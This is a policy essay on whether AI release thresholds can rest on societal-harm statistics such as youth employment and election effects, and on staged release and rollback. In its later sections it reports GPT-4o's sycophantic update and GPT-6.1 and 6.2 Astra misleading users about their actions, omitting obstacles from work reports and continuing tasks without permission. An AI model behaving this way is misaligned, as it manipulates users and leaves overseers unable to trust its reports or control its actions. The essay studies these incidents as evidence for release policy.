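The best-known evidence on AI and jobs concerns people at the start of their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month, up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how far language models could do or speed up the work, and divided them into fifths. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as it did in the other three fifths. In July 2025, this shortfall was 15%.

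Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall, and the researchers found no sign of job losses across the economy. Employers were hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) likewise suggests that AI may be slowing hiring without raising unemployment. A threshold based on the unemployment rate or on layoffs could therefore have missed the change.

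Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment growth for young workers was about 18 percentage points lower in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. They call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. The largest uncertainty concerns education. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation halved the gap to 9 points, and also adjusting for interest rates and remote work reduced it to 8 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Something other than AI may have hurt graduate jobs, or AI may have hurt those jobs in particular, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect it is meant to isolate.

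The main rival explanation is interest rates. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), both economists at Google, found in *Looking for the Ladder* that vacancies in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release. The US Federal Reserve had begun raising interest rates that March. They also explain how a general hiring freeze can seem to target young workers. If an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and hires and dismisses nobody for a year, the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter because no new 22-year-olds arrive. Every older group stays the same size because younger colleagues age into it.

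This argument is strong for 2022 and 2023 but weaker for the period that followed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and that adjusting only for occupations' sensitivity to interest rates barely changed it. The declines were also concentrated where people mostly used AI to automate tasks, a pattern that interest rates wouldn't explain. Replying to the criticism about timing, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) reported that the decline started later once the researchers adjusted for shocks to individual firms, and that it was still growing.

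Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used public data to measure how far young workers had fallen behind in exposed industries, compared with older workers and with other industries. The recent decline was about 16%. The same measure fell by about 15% and 18% during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, when generative AI could not have been the cause. The episodes differed in one respect: employment in exposed industries fell for both age groups in the earlier ones, while the recent estimate for older workers is slightly positive. Still, a release rule based on this measure alone would have wrongly attributed the earlier declines to AI.

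Researchers in Denmark can make a more direct comparison because they know who uses AI. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked large surveys of chatbot use to official employment records. They found that most employers in exposed occupations had adopted chatbots and that workers reported benefits, but that earnings and hours had not changed. They could rule out effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, reported that the finding held for early-career jobs too.

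Young Americans are probably finding it harder to enter exposed occupations, and AI is plausibly part of the reason, though how large a part is unknown. Even if AI were the whole reason, the statistic would not identify which model to block. If a regulator had decided in 2022 to stop the next release once the shortfall for young workers reached 15%, the July 2025 data would have triggered the rule, and it would have blocked whichever developer happened to be launching next.

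### The 2024 elections

Forecasts about elections were more dramatic. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2024* (2024), which drew on a survey of more than 1,400 experts, ranked misinformation and disinformation as the biggest risk of the next two years. The Forum expected them to be "one of the biggest ever challenges to the democratic process", and linked the danger to generative AI. Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, compared AI deepfakes of politicians to an atomic bomb that could change voters' preferences.

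Later assessments found much smaller effects than predicted. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, conclude that the predicted effects did not happen and that traditional influences, including politicians' own lies, mattered far more. They had reason to expect this because voters are very hard to persuade, even with the more than $15 billion that campaigns in the United States spent on the 2024 election cycle. An analysis of 40 field experiments had estimated that campaign contact and advertising have an average effect of zero on voters' choices in general elections. A later experiment exposed two million persuadable voters to eight months of political advertising and found only small effects on turnout.

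Those experiments tested conventional campaigning, so they don't settle what a personal conversation with a chatbot can do. Evidence from the elections themselves is thinner. Jordi Calvet-Bademunt cites the Alan Turing Institute, which found no significant evidence that AI altered results in European votes, including those in the UK and France. In *The AI Election Panic*, published by Tech Policy Press, he describes a consensus that fears about AI in elections were overblown. He adds that a lack of data made AI's effect hard to assess, and that the conclusion may not hold for local elections or other countries.

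The lack of data matters because a very small effect can decide a close election. Detecting a half-point shift in a candidate's support from 50%, with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, would require a randomised trial with about 157,000 people in each group. Ordinary polls can't detect a shift that small. A finding of "no significant evidence" is therefore strong evidence against a ten-point effect, but only weak evidence against a half-point one.

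An election result also comes too late to stop the model that might have influenced it. Before the vote, a regulator would have only incidents as evidence, such as the New Hampshire robocalls that used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting. Up to 20,000 people received the calls, according to Calvet-Bademunt. An investigator might trace such calls to a single product, but the calls alone don't show that the product changed an election.

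### Why the statistics don't point to one model

Better data would remove only some of the obstacles in these two cases. Monthly payroll records can shorten the delay before anyone notices a change. But employers may still take years to reorganise their work around a new technology, and developers replace their models much faster than that.

Several companies also release models into the same labour market. If ten models come out in a year and youth employment falls, researchers cannot tell from that one figure how much each model contributed. Records of which firms used which model would help, but firms choose their models, and those that choose different ones may differ in other ways.

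Separating AI's effects from other causes is a more familiar problem for economists. Recessions, interest rates and offshoring laws also affect employment, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that companies and governments are adding generative AI to already complex processes, which makes changes hard to trace. Researchers can narrow the possibilities by comparing occupations, following them for longer, and looking for patterns that only one explanation predicts. The dispute over interest rates is already easier to resolve because the gap kept growing after rates peaked.

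There is also no country without AI to compare with. Researchers compare heavy users with light users instead, but competition can distort the comparison. For example, one of two call-centre firms with 100 employees each might adopt a chatbot, win contracts from the other and grow to 110 employees, while its rival shrinks to 90. The comparison would suggest that adopting AI added 20 jobs, although total employment didn't change. If both firms had stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work, the comparison would show no effect.

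The final obstacle is that people disagree about what counts as harm, and no dataset can settle that disagreement. Revelio Labs found that half of the call-centre workers who change jobs in middle-income countries move to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay, while about 11% move into better-paid technical and similar roles. Meanwhile, customers may get cheaper help. If work moves from Ohio to Manila, one government would read the same statistic as a loss and another would read it as a gain.

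Population statistics can't support a release threshold for a single model, mainly because societal effects take time to appear and model releases overlap. Those effects also have other causes, and there is no society without AI to use for comparison. These two problems make estimates less certain, as they do for air pollution, but governments could still use the estimates to set rules for the whole industry. Legislatures should resolve the disagreement over harm.

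### The objection

A sceptic could raise a more damaging objection, that claims of societal harm cannot be refuted. When employment holds up, people who expect mass job losses can say that the effect hasn't arrived yet. When an election passes without an obvious disaster, people who expected harm can say that the damage was too diffuse to see. If no result could count against a claim, it cannot justify blocking a release, because nothing the developer did or discovered could answer it.

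The principle comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. In the debate about AI, Simon and Altay come closest to applying it, along with Iscenko and Curto Millet. Simon and Altay see the alarm about elections as part of a recurring cycle of panics over new technology, in which failed forecasts do little to prevent the next panic. Iscenko and Curto Millet point out that job advertisements in AI-exposed occupations also fell further than others in early 2020, before generative AI could have contributed. But both pairs mainly argue that particular claims are wrong, which assumes that evidence can count against them. The stronger objection, that a claim cannot be refuted, applies to what remains of the claim after its supporters have explained away the evidence against it.

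Some claims of societal harm do deserve the objection that they can't be refuted. In *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?*, published in 2024, the computer scientist Hany Farid wrote that AI misinformation would "definitely impact" the election, but that nobody knew how significantly. One robocall is enough to make that true, so no election result could refute it. This may be enough for a warning, which is what Farid was offering, but a regulator couldn't base a threshold on it. Claims about call centres raise a similar difficulty. In Fortune, the economist Emma Harrington suggested that AI may be making it easier to trade labour between countries by making translation easier. If both the growth in call-centre jobs in Manila and the decline elsewhere are evidence of AI's power, headcounts can't test the idea unless somebody specifies beforehand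 where jobs will grow and where they will disappear.

The logic is clearest in terms of odds:

odds of harm after a result = odds of harm before it × (chance of the result if the model is harmful ÷ chance of the result if it is harmless)

If people say that rising, flat and falling employment are equally likely after the release of a harmful model or a harmless one, the likelihood ratio is 1 whatever happens, so employment data don't change the odds that the model is harmful.

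A claim of societal harm that no data could refute could still justify blocking a release if the probability of harm were high enough before anyone collected data. But the block would then rest entirely on prior belief, with no contribution from population statistics, and no result could lift it. The objection therefore succeeds against a threshold that is supposed to respond to evidence.

The objection also applies to sceptics. Someone who attributes every fall in employment to interest rates, then to the pandemic, then to tariffs, also holds a view that cannot be refuted. Iscenko and Curto Millet avoid this by listing what people should watch in future, including wages, job advertisements and several measures of AI use. They also concede that "absence of evidence is not the same as evidence of absence".

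### A claim that could fail

The usual reply is that a claim about society becomes refutable once somebody specifies an indicator, a size and a date. This is right, and the data for one such claim already exist. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) belongs to a series that tracks US employment each month by age and exposure to AI. A claim based on the same kind of data could read:

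> In June 2027, employment of US workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most AI-exposed fifths of occupations will be at least 22% lower than if it had changed at the same rate since November 2022 as employment of that age group in the other three fifths. Over the same period, employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths will not have fallen. Both figures will come from the payroll sample and the ranking of occupations that Brynjolfsson and colleagues used in August 2026. If either prediction is wrong, the claim that AI is increasingly keeping young people out of these jobs has failed.

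The shortfall grew from 15% to 19% in eleven months, so at the same pace it would reach about 23% by June 2027. A cut-off of 22% allows for a little noise, but the claim would still fail if the shortfall stopped growing. The condition about older workers guards against mistaking the effects of a recession for those of AI, because employment in exposed industries fell for both age groups in the two earlier episodes that Meng and Chen examined.

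Even if both predictions came true, AI might not be the cause, so this claim is easier to refute than to confirm. The predictions also would not show which model was responsible. A government could reasonably commit to a response that covers every developer, such as requiring them to disclose how much of their business customers' use replaces human work. To block one model, the government would need a claim about that model, for example that firms chosen by lottery to receive it will hire at least 5% fewer people under 25 than firms that keep the old model, within a year.

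Election claims can also specify a size and a date. If someone had forecast that AI would change a national result by ten points in 2024, the later assessments would have refuted it. A better forecast for a future election might predict what share of voters will have heard a particular false story from a chatbot and still believe it on polling day. Researchers could measure that share with surveys, but they can hardly ever isolate the effect on the result.

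### What a weak test can rule out

People who fear societal harm also have a fair point when they say that nobody has looked hard enough. Suppose the probability that a model causes some harm is 20%, and a study looking for that harm has a 5% chance of a false alarm and finds nothing. If the study had only a 10% chance of detecting real harm, the probability falls to 19%. If it had an 80% chance, the probability falls to 5%. With a cut-off for blocking of 10%, as in the earlier example, only the second study would change the decision.

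The Danish study is a strong test, at least of the effect it measured. Anyone who claimed that chatbots had cut the earnings of the Danish workers who used them by 5% within two years should accept that they were wrong. They can still say that later models are more capable, but that is a new claim and needs its own effect size and date. Brookings' *Misunderstood mechanics* argues similarly about elections that society's past overestimates of online misinformation don't show that AI can't change the situation. That is true, but forecasters should expect less attention each time they postpone the date.

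### Weapons capabilities and harms that nobody has observed

A third reply is that the companies' firmest thresholds would fail the same test. Nobody has used a chatbot to kill thousands of people with a biological weapon, so rules about this danger also rest on harm that hasn't happened. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind calls its estimates of harm from biological and other weapons "highly uncertain given the lack of historical and empirical data". For AI systems that speed up AI research, the company doesn't attempt a numerical estimate. It set those thresholds where its research suggested "in a holistic sense" that stronger protections would be needed.

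The best public experiment on how much AI helps people with biology makes the comparison more uncomfortable. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on a series of tasks that model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned about half to use only the internet, while the others could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. Participants had to work out the methods and find the right materials without human guidance.

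Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with AI did better at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 procedural steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues conclude that the models gave a modest benefit without substantially increasing the number of people who finished all three tasks.

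A defender of biological thresholds can rightly answer that the trial was too small and that the models are now more than a year old. So few people finished that the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio ran from 0.24 to 2.62, which means AI might have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. The upper bound exceeds the limit of 1.8 that the FDA set for diabetes drugs in 2008. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%, the trial would have needed about 320 people per group, roughly four times as many as took part.

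These answers mean that the effect was too small for this study to detect or hasn't happened yet. The same answers supposedly discredit claims about jobs and elections. They are legitimate for biology, so a regulator can't reject them for society merely because of their form. In both fields, people who give these answers should say how large a study would change their minds.

### Where the comparison with weapons breaks down

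The comparison fails at the next step, because a developer can measure a capability before release and attribute it to one model. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro biology questions and asked experts to extract dangerous help from it. In these tests, its answers were generally accurate but not detailed enough to help people with low to medium resources cause severe harm, so the company judged the model to be below its critical level. The result could have been different. The company at first couldn't rule out that an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached that level, and concluded that it hadn't only after further analysis.

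The claim "This model can give a novice the missing steps" is therefore about a specific model at a specific time, and a test can contradict it before anyone outside has access. The link from that ability to a future attack remains uncertain, but a developer can apply the threshold without waiting for an attack. For effects on jobs and elections, the uncertain outcome is what has to be measured. A developer can't measure it before release and usually can't attribute it to its own model afterwards.

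This advantage has limits. The models in Hong and colleagues' trial belonged to a generation that was outperforming experts on biology benchmarks, but many participants couldn't turn that knowledge into results in the laboratory. People can therefore misjudge the danger even when a capability score is precise. The advantage also extends beyond weapons. Like biology tests, trials of manipulation measure one model before release, even though the harm they concern is social.

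Developers could measure what share of customer complaints a new model resolves without a person and treat a high score as a warning about jobs, but the score doesn't show whether employment will rise or fall. Punongbayan cites a study in which AI assistance raised the number of problems that support workers resolved per hour by 15%, and notes that lower costs could bring Philippine firms more work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found flat or rising employment in occupations where people mainly used AI to complement their own work. The same ability might therefore eliminate jobs at one firm and create them at another, depending on how employers use it and how much more service their customers want to buy.

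## Staged release and rollback

Nobody can observe a model's effects on jobs or elections, or effects on users that take months to develop, before people use it. A developer could therefore use a staged release instead of making a single decision before launch. It gives the model to a small group, measures what happens, and follows a rule for whether to expand to a larger group or roll back to an earlier version of the model.

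Staged release is a response to a problem that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what effects it will have. By the time they know, so many of them depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Staged release is an attempt to escape this Collingridge dilemma by learning some of the effects while the technology is still easy to change.

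OpenAI used a staged release in 2019 for GPT-2, an early language model that could write coherent paragraphs. In its report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company said it feared people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It released the smallest version in February, a larger one in May and the two largest after that. The whole process took nine months, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) reports that OpenAI hoped to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society get used to such models.

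OpenAI found "minimal evidence of misuse", which was one of its reasons for releasing the two largest versions of GPT-2. That finding is limited because people could run the model on their own computers, where OpenAI couldn't see what they wrote. OpenAI could have stopped the staged release at any point but not reversed it, since anyone who had downloaded a version could keep it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

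ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers, so the company can watch how people use a new version and replace it for everyone. In April 2025, it had to replace a harmful update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of how the update got through the company's checks.

The update combined several changes, including new ways of using people's feedback and ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward a model for good replies during training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.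 Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds that the model endorsed harmful and delusional statements.

OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good before launch. The company also ran an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage patterns with those for the old one. These users seemed to like the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy and did not yet include its research on emotional reliance. The company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' approval, and it launched the update.

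The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early use over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the model's system prompt to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. It later described the decision to launch as "the wrong call".

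The A/B test was in effect a small first stage, and it failed because OpenAI measured whether people liked the new version. People often enjoy flattery, so that measure was likely to favour a sycophantic model. With a hundred times as many users, OpenAI would probably have got the same answer with more confidence. Usage patterns have a similar weakness, because people who are becoming reliant on a chatbot also use it more. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, admitted that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The ratings by Claude users that Sharma and colleagues studied had the same weakness.

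The software developer Willison (2025) argues, in a post also called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, that the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B tests over the testers. That is easier to see in hindsight, and OpenAI didn't disclose in its account how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be harmless, so outsiders can't estimate how many false alarms such doubts would cause. But instead of launching or cancelling the update, OpenAI could have spent a week writing test conversations about the behaviour that bothered the testers. It expected the update to be "fairly subtle", so a week's delay would have done little harm, and a vague warning was enough to justify it.

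The rollback went well. OpenAI noticed the problem, reduced it and began to reverse the update within four days of starting the rollout. This was easier because users could notice the flattery in a single conversation. The same weekend of monitoring would have missed an update that slowly made people more reliant on the model.

### The promise to block launches

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to stop a launch. It committed to "blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests looked good. This commitment gives real weight to evidence that is hard to quantify, but it isn't yet a release threshold, because OpenAI didn't specify how bad a signal would have to be to block a launch.

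OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, which is the best evidence that it has applied the promise. Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one about staying within its authorised scope and one about reporting its actions. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reported that the model sometimes misled users about what it had done and continued tasks without asking permission. Pearl thought OpenAI deserved credit for not shipping what was simply "a faulty product".

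OpenAI thus blocked a release because of how a model behaved in tests, without waiting for it to harm a customer. The decision had drawbacks, and Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, noted that the news came a day before OpenAI's developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. But OpenAI planned to build later models on the same base, so it lost much less than the whole investment.

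The standard the company applied is less clear. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quoted the explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", without a definition of the bar. Seven weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's finding that the new model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. This resembles one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. The fault may have been milder this time, or OpenAI may have judged it less important, but without a published threshold outsiders can't tell whether the company applied the same standard to both models.

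The faults in GPT-6.1 also concerned how a model carries out tasks, which is quite different from flattery or emotional reliance. The evidence on those two subjects is mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety report on an October update to two models, has sections on mental health, deceptive interactions with users and cases that users flagged. OpenAI therefore now checks even an update for the kind of problem it missed in April 2025.

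But OpenAI had already launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, and outside testers found serious faults. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* compared replies to more than 4,000 prompts from before and after the launch. Some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay, but others failed and some had become worse. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert reached the parent. The institute called on OpenAI to pause marketing the product. OpenAI could have used a comparison like this to decide whether to roll back the release, if it had agreed beforehand which declines would require a rollback.

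### What a small stage can detect

Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, as ChatGPT did in April 2025, and a new version raises the rate of serious reliance from 15 to 18 in every 10,000 users. Releasing the new version to everyone would harm 150,000 more people, while stopping after a 1% stage would limit that number to 1,500.

A smaller stage harms fewer people but reveals only larger effects. The table assumes that the company compares each stage with an equally large group of randomly chosen users who keep the old version, and that it can identify every reliant user correctly. The significance level (5%) and power (80%) are the same as before.

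| Share of users in the stage | People | Extra people harmed | Smallest rise the company could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 15 | about 8 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 500,000 | 150 | about 2.2 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 5 million | 1,500 | about 0.7 in 10,000 |
| 100% | 500 million | 150,000 | none, because nobody is left to compare |

The company should therefore begin with a very small stage to catch gross faults, then expand only as far as it needs to detect the smallest effect that would change its decision. A stage of 0.1% of users would be enough to detect the rise if measurement were perfect. With the earlier automated grader, which catches 90% of reliant users and wrongly flags 1% of the others, the company would need about 2.5 million people in each group, and a 1% stage would still be large enough.

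A large first stage won't detect harm that appears after the stage ends. If reliance takes twelve weeks to appear and the stage lasts two, the company will see no difference between the groups and will expand to everyone. The first 1,500 cases will appear ten weeks later, and the rest of the users will be two weeks behind. If people have to use the new version for the full twelve weeks to become reliant, the company has those two weeks to notice the cases and withdraw the model before another 148,500 people are affected. It can notice them only if it has kept some users on the old version for comparison. If the damage happens in the first few weeks but becomes visible later, the rollback will come too late for almost everyone.

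The company could make the stage last twelve weeks. That would greatly change how companies now release models, since GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's newest Astra model for just under eleven weeks.

### When reversibility justifies a looser rule

A developer that can reverse a release needs less certainty before starting one. If releasing a harmful model (H) is nine times as bad as blocking a harmless one (B), the earlier B ÷ (B + H) rule sets the limit for a full release at a 10% probability of harm.

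Suppose the developer first releases the model to 1% of users, ignoring false alarms. If the developer always detects a harmful model during this stage and withdraws it, the model does only 0.01H of harm. The stage is then worth running unless the probability of harm is above 92%. If the developer detects only 80% of harmful models, the other 20% go on to reach everyone. A harmful model then does 0.208H of harm on average, and the limit drops to 35%. If the harm appears too late to detect during the stage, the limit is 10% again.

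To justify a looser rule before launch, a developer needs both the ability to roll back the release and good reason to think it would notice the harm in time. OpenAI could reverse the GPT-4o update within days, but its A/B test couldn't detect sycophancy, so the test didn't justify being less careful.

The 92% figure also means that, under the formula, a company could be 90% sure that a new version would harm people and still conclude that it should try the version on five million of them. No research ethics committee would allow that. Before any stage, the developer should have to show that serious harm is unlikely, regardless of the total the formula gives.

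### Models that developers cannot take back

A developer can't roll back a model whose weights people can download. It can publish a corrected version, but it can't delete the copies people already have. The developer should therefore use the 10% limit in the example even if it could detect the harm quickly.

A developer can also lose this choice through a leak. Stability AI first released Stable Diffusion, an image generator, through a hosted service and planned to release the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, somebody leaked the weights after 12 days. Serious research on social effects generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years, so the first stage ended before anyone could have learned very much from it.

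Users' attachment can make even a hosted model hard to withdraw. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 when it launched GPT-5. Many users protested, some describing the model as a friend, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. Users protested again when the company retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day by then, but on a service with hundreds of millions of users, that can be several hundred thousand people.

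The rollback in April 2025 caused no comparable trouble, probably because the faulty update had been in use for only a few days and people returned to a version they already knew. Over a year or more, users build habits and relationships around a model, and their distress at losing it becomes part of B, the loss from acting against a harmless model. A rule about emotional reliance is therefore awkward to apply, because withdrawing a model hurts users more the more they rely on it. A developer can reduce this problem by setting the trigger early, before most users become attached, and by withdrawing an established model gradually.

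### Unrepresentative users and missing consent

The first people to use a model often differ from those it is most likely to harm. GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations and then, within days, to paying ChatGPT users, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). Engineers at a large company are good at finding security flaws, but we can learn little from their experience about how a lonely 15-year-old would respond to the model.

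Volunteers have the same drawback. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI planned an optional "alpha" phase for users who wanted to give direct feedback. Suppose that people with a history of serious mental illness are one-fifth as common among such volunteers as among all users, and that only people with this history become seriously reliant. The rate in the example would then rise from 3 to 3.6 in 10,000 among volunteers, instead of from 15 to 18. Detecting that increase would take about 1.4 million people per group, five times as many as before.

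Random selection avoids the self-selection of alpha tests, but usually means that people take part without knowing it. ChatGPT's users had little chance to object to the April 2025 update, which OpenAI didn't proactively announce even at full release because it expected the change to be subtle. An untested launch would expose everybody to the same unknown risk, also without asking. That is a good reason to test on 1% of users before releasing to 100%, but it doesn't excuse secrecy. A company could invite a random sample of users, explain that it is testing for effects on wellbeing, and randomly assign those who agree to the old or new version. People who accept will still differ somewhat from those who refuse, but the invitation would reach people who would never sign up for an alpha test.

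Effects on society are even harder to detect in a small release stage. Teachers will keep assigning essays if 1% of their students have a chatbot that writes good ones, but if every student has one, schools may change how they teach and test. Those changes could matter more than the chatbot's effects on the first 1%. Comparing users with non-users can also mislead, because people who don't use a model still read what others write with it.

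A company could instead release the model to everyone in some towns or regions and compare them with others. This would reveal some local effects, such as changes in how schools set homework. But a comparison of twenty towns has a sample size of only twenty, however many people live in them, so it will miss anything but a large effect. The company would also learn nothing about changes that happen only when a whole country or industry adopts the model.

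### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Some developers have recently held models at an early stage of release for much longer than OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o lasted, though they did so because of the models' capabilities. In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. About two months later it publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

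Staged release has since become a pattern. The blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) reports that Anthropic reserved Claude Mythos 5.1 for hand-picked organisations in September while it launched Fable 5.1 for everyone else. OpenAI likewise decided to offer GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities first to a group of testers and later to more people working on defence. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that OpenAI's pause in August might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

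These stages have a different purpose from the one in the example. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview mainly to give defenders a head start on attackers, and it already had evidence of the dangerous ability before it gave the model to any organisation. A developer that stages a release to study reliance doesn't yet know whether there is a problem. Organisations that join Project Glasswing also agree to take part knowing what they are getting, unlike people whom a company places in an A/B test without telling them.

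The precedent still weakens the argument that competition makes long stages impossible. Anthropic kept a leading model from most of its customers for about two months. A company that will do that over the risk of cyberattacks could keep a new companion feature at 1% of users for twelve weeks. Doing so would probably lose it less revenue, since everyone could keep using the rest of the product.

A company could also adopt the practice of offering different versions of a model to different groups. If a more intimate voice seemed risky for teenagers, for example, the company could offer that voice only to adults and continue to study it, without delaying the underlying model for anyone.

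### What a rollback trigger should specify

OpenAI reversed the GPT-4o update because people at the company looked at the evidence over a weekend and decided that it was bad enough. That worked when the fault was obvious. For a less obvious harm, a company would have more room to explain away bad results, so it should write the rule before the release begins. A trigger needs a measure, a level, an observation period and somebody with the authority to act. For the chatbot in the example, it could read:

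The company will give the new version to a random 1% of adult users and compare them with another 1% who keep the old one. An automated grader will flag possible cases of serious reliance, and clinicians who don't know which version a person used will check a random sample of the flags. After twelve weeks, the company will expand the release if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the increase in serious reliance is below 3 in 10,000. If the best estimate is 3 in 10,000 or higher, it will restore the old version within two days. Otherwise it will keep the release at 1% and continue the study. The head of safety can order a rollback at any time, and only an outside panel can cancel one.

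With five million people in each group and the imperfect grader, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 1.5 in 10,000. A version that caused no extra reliance would pass about 98% of the time, while one that added 3 cases in 10,000 would pass less than 3% of the time. These rates depend on the grader making the same errors with both versions, so the clinicians have to check its flags.

The rule includes the option of keeping the release at 1% because a company that must either expand or withdraw will be tempted to treat an unclear result as a pass. Staying at 1% gives the company a reason to collect better evidence, as the FDA's limits did for makers of diabetes drugs.

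The observation period should match how quickly the harm appears. Two days were enough to recognise the sycophancy of April 2025, so a company should also check for gross faults every day, under a separate rule. But repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If the company checks the data ten times and acts on the first result that is significant at the 5% level, it has about a 19% chance of a false alarm. Clinical trials deal with this by requiring stronger evidence at each check. With ten equally spaced checks, a significance level of about 1% at each one keeps the overall chance near 5%.

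Who should decide is more controversial. Jackson agreed with OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra but called it "negligent and naive" to leave such decisions to any private company. A developer gains from having the best model on the market, and its rivals may take advantage of any delay. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

That argument is strong for major models, but it would be hard to apply to every update. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year, and a regulator that needed a month to review evidence would have been far too slow in April 2025. It would be more practical for the regulator to approve the rollback trigger in advance and inspect the results, while the company carries out the rollback.

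An independent body could also help run the stages. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access. Outside testers would then have less reason to fear that the developer would cut them off for unflattering reports. The board could also include groups that a developer might overlook, and could serve as the panel with the power to cancel a rollback.

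Until such a board exists, a company can at least make it easier to stop or reverse a release than to expand it. One senior safety employee should be able to stop an expansion or restore the old version, while expanding should require a written decision based on the results. If the observation period ends and the data are missing or unusable, the release should stay at its current stage.
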